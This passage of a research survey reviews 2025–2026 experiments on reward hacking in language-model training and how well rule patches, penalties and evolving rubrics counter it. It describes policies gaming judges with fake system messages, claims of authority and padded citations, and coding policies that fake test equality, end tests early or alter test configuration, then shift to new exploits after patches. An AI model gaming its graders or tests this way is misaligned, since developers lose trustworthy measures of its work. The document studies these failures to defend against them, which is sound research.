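One training reward gave credit for citing the right features but did not penalize citing irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Its reward reached 0.974, but its true score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.692. Two policies trained on the exact reward, which penalized irrelevant features, reached 0.838 and 0.905. The padding reward was tried in only one run on an artificial task, but the result shows that rewarding inclusion alone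 can cause padding even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

If missing penalties are the cause, adding them should help. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eat Your Precision*, using nearly the same set-up as the audit, with the same starting model and medical prompts from the same collection. They wrote two general rules to counter the hacking they had observed. One required every part of the response to be necessary, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential", and the other required every claim to be correct. In a separate run, they had a language model raise the weights of the existing criteria about faults. They also tried replacing the reward with an F1 score that combined rubric coverage with precision, the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct.

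| Reward | Win rate over the starting model | Length compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| Two general rules added | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| More weight on existing fault criteria | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
| F1 score, judge asked directly about each sentence | 44.0% | 1.8 times |
| F1 score, necessity worked out from the rubric | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

This is one of the most discouraging results for patching. The two rules described the right faults in plain language and applied from the first step of training, but they barely changed the policy. They helped somewhat more on HealthBench, where they raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 7.1% to 18.5%, but the policy still usually lost.

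The fourth row shows that the content of the rules was probably not the problem. It uses the same two requirements, necessity and correctness, but applies them to every sentence and gives them as much weight as the rest of the rubric combined. As ordinary criteria, they were two all-or-nothing items on a long list. A response of 9,000 characters will almost always contain something unnecessary, so every response in a GRPO group is likely to fail the necessity rule, which then has no effect. With a score for each sentence, removing one useless sentence raises the reward slightly, so training can reinforce small improvements. Ryu and colleagues did not separate the effects of the extra weight and the finer scoring.

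*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the failure to summing the criteria, which lets a response make up for missing the one piece of advice that matters by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the starting model's answers. Naming one more relevant item raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

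They then grouped the criteria, without changing their wording, so that a response earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. The policy trained with this reward scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 when the reward summed the criteria. Forcing shorter answers gave 27.1, and reweighting the criteria gave 25.3. Grouping recovered only about a third of the loss from the untrained model's score of 54.1.

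The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also has a language model rewrite each group as a single description ending in a failure clause. This clause resembles a patch and states a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. In the experiment on edited answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the ordinary rubric reward by 0.3 points but lowered the new reward by 5.8. After training, the policy scored 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

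## Controlled experiments: what the policy exploits after one exploit is blocked

A working patch removes the reward for one exploit. If the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy is right, the policy will then adopt a similar exploit. Developers' reports are a poor test of this prediction because few include a run without the patch. In 2026, several groups ran controlled experiments in which they knew the main exploits in advance, and some of these groups blocked exploits to see what the policy did next.

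### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues began by asking which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. A language-model judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, such as a bare claim to be correct, a fake system message or a phrase that only introduces reasoning. The researchers studied 14 such patterns and seven judges.

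For each pattern, they measured how often the starting policy produced it, $p$, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, $a$. Each training step used 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded responses per step, which they call the pattern's exposure, was

$$\text{exposure} = 256\,p\,a.$$

In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims, for an exposure of 3.3. In 0.59% of responses, the policy asserted that its answer could be proved but did not prove it. The judge accepted 90% of these assertions, for an exposure of 1.4. Testing only the judge would have made the unproved assertions look like the greater risk, but the claims of authority took over first, at step 60.

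The original policy produced any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers introduced them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judge accepted it.

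An exploit took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. Exposure also predicted the number of steps before the first takeover, which was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the 300 steps of a main run. If the same relationship holds for patches, a rule that halves the judge's acceptance of an exploit would roughly double the time before the exploit takes over, which could be enough to prevent a takeover in a short run.

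All 12 takeovers happened on hard problems, for a reason that also affects how strong a patch must be. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 65% of responses to easy ones. If a judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight responses, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}},$$

which is about 1.9 when $q$ is 20% and 0.7 when it is 65%. An exploit therefore earns much more on problems that the policy usually gets wrong. Since only an above-average reward reinforces a response, a patch might be enough on easy problems if it brought the judge's acceptance of the exploit below 65%, while on hard problems it would have to bring it below 20%. Developers who test a patch mainly on prompts that the policy already handles well could therefore overrate it.

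### Blocking one exploit

To simulate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of these runs with the same starting policy, judge and random seed, but added a rule in code that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and the exploit that had taken over first in the original run did so again. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had originally taken over first, and a different one took over 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other. They evaluated the policy every 10 steps, so these delays are barely measurable.

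Before training, the researchers recorded their predictions of which exploit would take over in each run. Exposure predicted the right exploit in three of the four runs, and the judge's acceptance rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the predicted exploit was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so the fake message had almost no advantage over an ordinary response and never spread.

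The code that recognised the patterns matched all 6,123 labelled examples and flagged none of 12,500 correct solutions, so the block was close to perfect. The policy can therefore move to another exploit even if a rule never misses the one it forbids. With a written rule, the judge would also miss some rewordings of the exploit.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates how quickly displacement happens. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so the policy already had several alternatives when the researchers blocked one. Three comparable runs without planted patterns produced no takeover in 300 steps. If a developer forbids an exploit such as self-praise, whether a larger policy has another one available depends on what else it already does and what else its judge scores too highly.

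A policy can also change exploits without any patch. In six other runs, the researchers planted only two patterns. In three of them, the second pattern became dominant 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches what that exploit earns, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more readily can still spread. The judge did accept the later pattern more readily in every run where one became dominant after another. A new exploit that appears after a patch might therefore have appeared anyway, and only a parallel run without the patch can show whether the patch caused it.

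### Blocking two exploits out of three

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, blocked exploits in a larger policy that was already hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. The test software had three known weaknesses: a program could fake equality with the expected answer, end the tests early or alter their configuration. They used a complete set of tests, which gave no reward, to measure whether the program really worked.

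By step 180, about 40% of the policy's programs passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. The researchers then copied the policy and trained each copy further under a different reward, without telling it about the change. For three copies, they fixed two of the weaknesses and left one open.

| Exploit left open | Share of programs using it 60 steps later |
|---|---|
| Faking equality | 61% |
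| Altering the test configuration | 54% |
| Ending the tests early | 49% |

The open exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacking in each copy, which implies total hacking rates between about 54% and 72%. With all three weaknesses open, hacking levelled off near 65%. Repairing two of the three weaknesses therefore changed which exploit the policy mostly used but had little effect on how often it hacked.

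Beigi and colleagues regularly asked the policy to assess a fixed set of programs, including some that cheated. Its explanations of how the remaining exploit worked improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using that exploit more. A developer could ask a policy similar questions after a patch, but someone would have to think of the possible exploits first.

Another copy of the policy trained on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while honest solutions recovered. Displacement is therefore not inevitable when the new reward leaves nothing to exploit. But the policy could still explain the exploits as well as before, and when the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it had originally taken to reach that level. A developer who deletes a rule because the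 exploit has disappeared may therefore see the exploit return quickly.

These repairs changed test software, so they don't show how rewording a rule would affect hacking. They do suggest that closing several weaknesses together is much better than closing them one at a time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this with tests of AI agents. Making their environment harder to exploit reduced the hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. The most effective single measure reduced hacking by only 41.5%, while all the measures together reduced it by 87.7%. These agents were no longer training, so no reward could strengthen whatever exploits remained.

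### How quickly a policy finds a known bias

The maths and coding exploits replace the task with something that is obviously not an answer. With a rubric, an exploit is usually a stylistic feature of an otherwise ordinary response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a test environment for exploits of this kind. One judge scores each response by the rubric. A second judge looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the training code adds a bonus when it finds one:

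$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus is Baldo and colleagues' penalty with the sign reversed. Because the researchers know the bias and record the two parts of the reward separately, they can date the start of hacking to when the bonus rises and the feature becomes common among high-scoring responses.

In each of eight runs, Qwen3-4B was trained on either instruction-following or medical prompts with one of four added biases. The policy exploited the bias in six of the runs. The table gives the step at which hacking started and the policy's later score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. Policies trained without an added bias scored 33.3 on the instruction-following benchmark and 47.4 on the medical one.

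| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine, warm closing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine, particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

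The researchers use "discoverability" to mean how quickly a policy finds a bias. They explain it with the odds ratio, which compares how common the rewarded feature was among good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means good responses were more likely to have the feature. Training on the rubric then makes it more common even without the bonus, and the policy soon learns that the feature itself raises the reward. Early on, self-praise was more common in bad responses, so training on the rubric discouraged it and the policy took much longer to exploit it.

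The order fits this explanation on both tasks, but the evidence comes from only six runs. How common each feature was at the start may also matter, as it did for Lyu and colleagues. The researchers themselves suggest rarity as the reason two of the biases, warm phrases on the instruction task and a fixed format on the medical task, never led to hacking.

Exploitability is how quickly hacking spreads once it has started. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread far more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When prompted directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

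Self-praise, the exploit that developers have patched most often, was the last to appear on both tasks and did the most damage. A developer who tested a rule against it in a 300-step run of this kind would have seen no self-praise with or without the rule. The first exploit to appear is not always the most harmful, so exposure alone is a limited guide to patching.

The researchers also varied the size of the bonus. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed hacking from step 70 to step 133 for particular words in medicine, and from step 262 to step 316 for the fixed format. Once hacking began, the format spread at almost the same rate with every bonus size. A partial patch that removes 70% of an exploit's reward may therefore only delay it.

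They did not test any remedy, written or otherwise, but they built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without seeing the separate rewards. Its better version was off by an average of 20 steps. Its descriptions of the hacking were less reliable. A second version attributed the warm closing phrases to verbosity and the medical self-praise to a formatting template. Rules based on those descriptions would have forbidden the wrong behaviour.

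### Written patches that the policy can read

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested patches written in plain language. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or other authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those institutions to fictional worlds.

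The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, then writes a strategy. Gemini 3 Flash determines which actions the strategy involves and what score they earn in the simulated system. When a strategy succeeds by exploiting a loophole, Gemini writes a patch to close it, and the policy reads that patch in the next iteration. With an instructable reward model, by contrast, only the scorer reads the rules.

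The policy produces six strategies per iteration. Those that comply with the patches receive a rank $q$ between 0 and 1 according to their scores, and the reward is

$$
r =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if the strategy breaks a patch or is malformed,}\\
0.5 + q & \text{if it complies but does not beat the best score so far,}\\
1 + q & \text{if it complies and beats the best score so far.}
\end{cases}
$$

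Suppose two of the six strategies break a patch, four comply with evenly spaced ranks, and the top one sets a new record. The top strategy's reward is 2 and the group's average is 0.75, so its advantage is 1.25. Without the 0.5 bonus for setting a record, its advantage would be about 0.83, so the bonus makes training favour the new strategy 50% more strongly.

After ten iterations on each of the historical systems, the policy had found strategies that matched 61.25% of the real patches, although its prompt never mentioned loopholes. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 pairs. A comparison with two methods that do no training shows how much of the policy's match rate came from moving between loopholes.

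| Method | Matched by the first strategy found | Matched by all strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 strategies at once, no patches shown | 33.75% | 53.75% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing patch list | 31.87% | 42.81% |
| Reinforcement learning with the growing patch list | 44.37% | 61.25% |

The first strategy alone matched 44.37% of the real patches, and it appeared before any patch against a discovered loophole existed, so most of the 61.25% is not evidence of displacement. At most about 17 percentage points came after the policy had begun to read new patches. The first strategy could match so many because one strategy can exploit several loopholes at once. A plan for buying cheap airline tickets, for instance, matched nine of the ten real amendments in its environment. The untrained model also matched fewer real patches when it read the list than when it did not, so the written patches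 may have restrained it somewhat.

The drug patent environment shows displacement more clearly. Its rules allow brand-name manufacturers to delay cheaper generic copies in several ways, and successive patches each blocked a different one. An early patch stopped manufacturers from obtaining repeated 30-month delays, as a US law did in 2003. Later patches restricted settlements that paid competitors to wait, and then limited lawsuits and switches to slightly altered products.

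### Does patching converge?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest between loopholes and patches "does not converge to stability". Their main evidence comes from longer runs of 100 iterations in each of five environments.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
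| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The patches may have helped even though the number of loopholes kept rising. Reported scores in four of the five environments peaked and then declined, so the later loopholes scored lower. A developer who patches a language model would count that as progress. The pass rates are harder to interpret. By the last iteration, the patches may have excluded almost every exploit, or there may have been so many patches that even a legitimate strategy violated one. The experiment did not measure how many legitimate strategies the patches blocked.

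The reward in SocioHack also encourages the policy to keep searching for higher-scoring strategies. It includes a bonus for a record score but nothing for respecting the purpose of a regulation, so it favors an honest strategy only if that strategy happens to score highest. An ordinary rubric also rewards good answers, so a policy can still earn reward by improving its answers after an exploit is blocked.

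The bonus for records cannot be the whole explanation. In the airline environment, the first iteration produced the best score, so no later strategy received the bonus, but the policy still found many more loopholes. Ranking strategies by score was apparently enough to keep the search going. Running the experiment without the bonus, and with some reward for serving a regulation's purpose, would show how much the conclusion depends on these design choices.

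Larger penalties did not stop the policy from searching for loopholes either. Liu and colleagues multiplied the deductions in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. Higher deductions delayed the first loophole, but the share of real patches matched stayed roughly the same. The deductions apply to outcomes such as a suspended account, so a strategy that avoids detection loses no points, however large the deductions are. KL penalties of five strengths also made almost no difference in the three environments where the researchers tried them.

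Among these experiments, only the long runs provide evidence about how the wording of a patch matters. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later strategies kept the same underlying exploit but described it in terms that complied with the patches. The researchers attribute this to the patches, many of which restricted the visible features that had earned points but not the underlying mechanism. They base this on reading the strategies and do not report how often it happened. Gemini wrote each patch automatically in response to a successful strategy, so a person who studied several related strategies might have written broader patches.

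A loophole's depth can be measured by how many patches it needs or by how well it survives patches written for other loopholes. For the first measure, Gemini estimated how many independent patches each loophole would need. On average, loopholes found by reinforcement learning needed about as many as those found by EvoPrompt, a method that combines and mutates strategies without training the policy. For the second, the researchers pooled the strategies from all the methods and, in each of five rounds, patched the most common remaining loophole. The strategies from reinforcement learning survived markedly longer, so patches against common loopholes gave less protection against them. However, the strategies were fixed, so the test does not show a policy adapting to a patch.

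Training on the historical systems also improved the policy's search in other systems. Its best checkpoint matched over 15 percentage points more patches in the invented and fictional systems than policies trained directly on those systems. Selecting the best checkpoint inflates this result, but the result is consistent with the coding experiment, in which the policy could still explain exploits that no longer earned reward. In both cases, the policy had learned something more general than the particular exploit that a patch would forbid.

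### Choosing what to patch first

The maths and coding experiments are the better evidence for displacement, because both compare a blocked policy with one trained without the block. Both implemented the block in code, on tasks where a policy that cheats doesn't solve the problem at all. SocioHack tests written patches, but its policy reads them and its reward encourages continued search. CHERRL covers the stylistic exploits that developers most often patch, but nobody has used it to test a patch. None of these experiments adds a principle to a reward model's input partway through a run and counts the exploits before and after.

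A developer with a list of suspected exploits can still use exposure to choose among them. Measuring it requires a sample of the policy's responses and a test of how often the judge accepts each exploit. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses per measurement, about 5% of what one of their training runs generated. The exploit with the highest exposure is the most urgent, unless the judge accepts it no more often than an ordinary response. Rules against the few with the next-highest exposure are worth adding at the same time, since blocking only the first may gain very little.

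Harm also matters, so a developer could reasonably write a rule against self-praise before one against a favourite word, even if the word would spread sooner. The measurements also need repeating as the policy changes. In the runs with two planted patterns, the patterns that later took over had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 before training, so a developer who checked only at the start would have dismissed them.

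## Training experiments that add new rules while the policy learns

A policy's exploits change as it learns, so a developer who patches by hand has to keep reading new responses. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give this job to a language model, which reads a sample of the policy's latest responses, looks for behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, and writes a rule about it. A judge applies the rule to later responses, and the training code drops rules that no longer catch anything or no longer distinguish between responses. The cycle repeats until training ends.

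### Penalties on top of a preference reward model

Dynalize is the closest of these methods to ordinary patching. Baldo and colleagues kept a preference reward model as the main reward and had a language model add only prohibitions. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In one, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from human preferences between stories.

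Each training step used 32 prompts with 16 responses to each. Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large model, read 32 responses from the previous batch, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the current penalties. Labels marked the responses that had scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those. GLM 5.2 looked for flaws in them and described each flaw in a sentence or two that a judge could check on a single response. A proposed penalty needed examples from at least two prompts, and a second check discarded it if an existing penalty covered the behaviour. Each review added at most one penalty.

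A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checked every response against the whole list, and the training code subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied. A penalty was dropped from the list when no sampled response triggered it. New penalties were proposed in the background, so training did not wait for them.

Requiring examples from two prompts guards against rules based on one odd response, but it makes rare exploits harder to catch. If a pattern occurs in 5% of responses, regardless of the prompt, a sample of this kind has a 47% chance of containing it under two or more prompts. For a pattern in 1% of responses, the chance is about 4%.

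The counselling benchmark, MindEval, rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. The story benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, gives scores from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, no penalties | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, no penalties | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
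| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the benchmark scores peaked and then fell while the reward-model scores kept rising. Dynalize raised both peaks and made the later declines about 60% smaller. The reward model was badly wrong about the stories. It gave one policy a lead of 1.26 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 78% chance that a person prefers that policy's story, but the policy scored clearly lower on the benchmark.

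GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models regrade the same conversations. Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training under these judges, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. They report no such check for stories.

About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers using natural language and avoiding repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Many of the penalties target these faults directly. Scores on the other four criteria, including clinical accuracy, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the penalties improved more than style.

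The experiment shows that the penalties helped, but not that they had to be written during training, because no run used a fixed list of penalties.

### What happened to individual penalties

GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Their effect is clearest on the habit of opening replies with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered the habit took effect. This was probably the penalty against conversational filler, added at step 47, which gives "Okay, so" as an example.

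This is better evidence for a written patch than most developers' reports, because a parallel run shows what happened without the penalty. Several other penalties were already active when the habit began to spread but did not stop it. GLM 5.2 could detect the repetition because it read 32 responses at once, and the judge only had to recognise the opening in a single reply.

Filler persisted at a low rate until the end of training, as did two other common habits, asking several questions at once and telling patients what they had just realised. Rarer behaviours, such as breaking up sentences with dashes or promising that an exercise would be no burden, disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties were removed from the list. The penalties for common habits stayed, so the list tended to grow.

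At the end of training, replies from the policy trained without penalties showed an average of more than four of the 20 behaviours. This was almost three times as many as at the start, so the starting average must have been roughly one and a half. The average for Dynalize at the end was below two, which suggests that the penalties mainly stopped the behaviours from spreading and removed few that the policy already had.

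Baldo and colleagues do not report whether another opening replaced "Okay". They print four replies from the policy trained with Dynalize, and all four begin by acknowledging what the patient said, in one case with "Got it." Four replies are too few to show whether a new opening took over, but counting the most common openings before and after step 47 would test for this.

An exploit can also return after its penalty is removed. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length was added to the list at step 25, and GLM 5.2 had to add it again at step 45. Beigi and colleagues saw something similar in their coding experiment, where hacking came back quickly once they restored the flawed tests. Keeping an inactive penalty on the list would make the judge's prompt longer, but it might stop the exploit from returning.

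Some patterns spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the story run without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%. Almost all the finished stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the reasoning changes because it is part of the context the policy uses to write its answer. They warn that repetitive reasoning could make a model harder to monitor, since developers read these traces to understand its behaviour. They report that Dynalize suppressed such patterns.

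### Longer conversations and the limits of the method

A reward model given a whole conversation might penalise repetition without a written rule against it. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, scored each reply given the conversation so far, and averaged the scores. Hacking still occurred without penalties, as the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. GLM 5.2 wrote 13 penalties in this run, and some matched those from the single-reply run, including penalties for stacking questions and for offering patients a choice of interpretations.

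The code subtracted each penalty at most once per conversation, however many replies triggered it. If a habit adds 0.6 to the score of every reply that contains it, using it once in a four-reply conversation raises the average score by 0.15 but incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the reward falls by 0.35. Using it in all four replies raises the average by 0.6 for the same penalty, so the reward rises by 0.1. This discourages occasional use more than constant repetition, which was the original problem. Applying the penalty to each reply and averaging the penalties along with the scores would avoid this.

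Dynalize can't prevent an exploit that hasn't appeared yet, because GLM 5.2 only reads what the policy has written. Judging every response also adds to the cost of training. Each experiment used one narrow task, and Baldo and colleagues expect exploits to be harder to detect when a policy trains on many kinds of task at once.

### New criteria from comparing responses

Two earlier methods add criteria to rubrics, and each criterion usually applies to only one prompt. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long reports with citations. A language model first searched the web for each question and wrote starting criteria. Then, at every training step, GPT-4.1 read all the current responses to a question, with their search results and the existing criteria, and wrote new criteria. Positive criteria rewarded strengths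 or useful facts that the rubric had missed, and negative criteria penalised bad behaviour. Their example of a hack is copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

Each question has its own rubric, so a criterion against copying that GPT-4.1 writes for one question does not affect any other. If the policy copies on every question, GPT-4.1 has to find the problem again for each one, whereas a principle that applies to every prompt would need to be written only once.

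The training code discards any criterion on which all responses to a question score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. This suits GRPO, but it also means that the code discards a criterion against copying when every response copies its sources. Dynalize would keep such a criterion, so the penalty would take effect as soon as a response that didn't copy appeared.

Training without the evolving criteria reduced the average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Shao and colleagues attribute this to criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote from new knowledge the policy found in its searches. They did not test the negative criteria separately or count how often the policy copied text. The models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that policies may have learned the preferences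 of the training judge.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) looked for hacking more deliberately. Before each update, they paired eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini read each pair along with the existing rubric and wrote criteria for any important differences the rubric didn't cover. In its prompt, they explained reward hacking and instructed it to look for responses that gamed the rubric. They used another prompt to merge overlapping criteria, which left about eight new ones for each question.

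The argument for adding criteria is that the gaps in a rubric distort training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. If $g_U$ is the direction in which the true reward would push the policy and $g_R$ is the direction in which the rubric pushes it, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\; \lVert w_I \rVert_1 ,$$

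where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion reduces the largest possible error. The result assumes that every new criterion belongs on the complete list and that the judge applies it correctly, and both assumptions can fail when a language model does the work.

The researchers compared their method with human-written rubrics alone and with the same rubrics plus a fixed set of general requirements that earlier work had recommended to protect against hacking. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with and without adjusting for response length.

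| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With new criteria, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With new criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria raised the ordinary win rate by about 8 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 2.4 to 3.5, so much of the apparent gain came with longer answers. After the adjustment, the version that used the previous step scored almost the same as the fixed requirements. Its advantage was clearer on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general instructions, where it won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 53.8% for the fixed requirements.

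Rezaei and colleagues did not measure hacking directly. They sorted the rubric changes by theme, and the group that included rules against gaming accounted for 7.69%. Most of the other common themes concerned what a good answer should contain, such as practical advice, evidence or causal explanations.

### Rewording criteria and testing the changes

A new rule doesn't help if the judge gives credit for content that isn't in the response. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) measured this by taking 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and having GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content therefore made little difference to the verdict.

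This method mostly changes existing criteria. At the end of each training stage, a language model reads some of the policy's responses and proposes a clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a response can't earn credit just by mentioning that guidelines vary by region. The new wording takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

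The method also gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails. During training, a response gets three scores on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports its claims, and only the lowest score counts. This limits the credit a response can get when required content is missing, even if the judge is too generous about whether it satisfies the criterion.

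With Qwen3-4B, this method scored 13.02 on a difficult medical benchmark, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO on a fixed rubric. A variant of GRPO reached 13.28 without the method, so changing the training algorithm helped just as much. Freezing the wording and the weights lowered the score by 3.17 points, while removing the checks for content and support lowered it by 1.22. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, and when they compared the method's parts, they measured benchmark scores, not how often the policy received credit for missing content.

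Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did measure hacking in *EvoRS*. They argue that adding a criterion may achieve little if the score is an average, because a response can break the new rule and still score well. Every five training steps, an agent built on GPT-5.4 studied recent responses and their scores, then proposed several changes to the reward. These could alter the criteria, how the judge scored them or how the code combined the scores. The system rescored the same responses under the current reward and each proposal. It adopted a proposal only if the proposal fixed the fault and left the rewards of clean responses largely unchanged.

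The researchers compared this reward with others for training Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play. An audit counted hacking patterns that they had defined in advance and hidden from the agent.

| Reward used in training | Hacking, writing | Hacking, role-play | Quality, writing | Quality, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 6.1% | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 13.8% | 7.4% | 56.3 | 59.9 |
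| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 8.5% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Evolving criteria, after Shao and colleagues | 11.0% | 9.6% | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On the writing task, the evolving criteria reduced hacking compared with either fixed rubric, but left it higher than before training. On the role-play task, they made hacking worse. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model can keep adding criteria without controlling hacking. The original method also used web searches and had a different task, so this is not quite a test of it. EvoRS was the only method that reduced hacking below the starting level on both the writing and role-play tasks.

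When Li and colleagues allowed the agent to change only the criteria, the gain in role-play quality over the untrained model shrank from 4.8 points to 0.2, while in writing about four fifths of the gain remained. A small test, with only 20 responses that invented authoritative sources, suggests why the scoring method can matter so much. Those responses averaged 0.96 from a checklist, 0.71 from a judge that graded quality on a continuous scale, and 0.42 from a scorer that deducted points for flaws. This supports Dynalize's choice to subtract penalties from the score instead of averaging them in.

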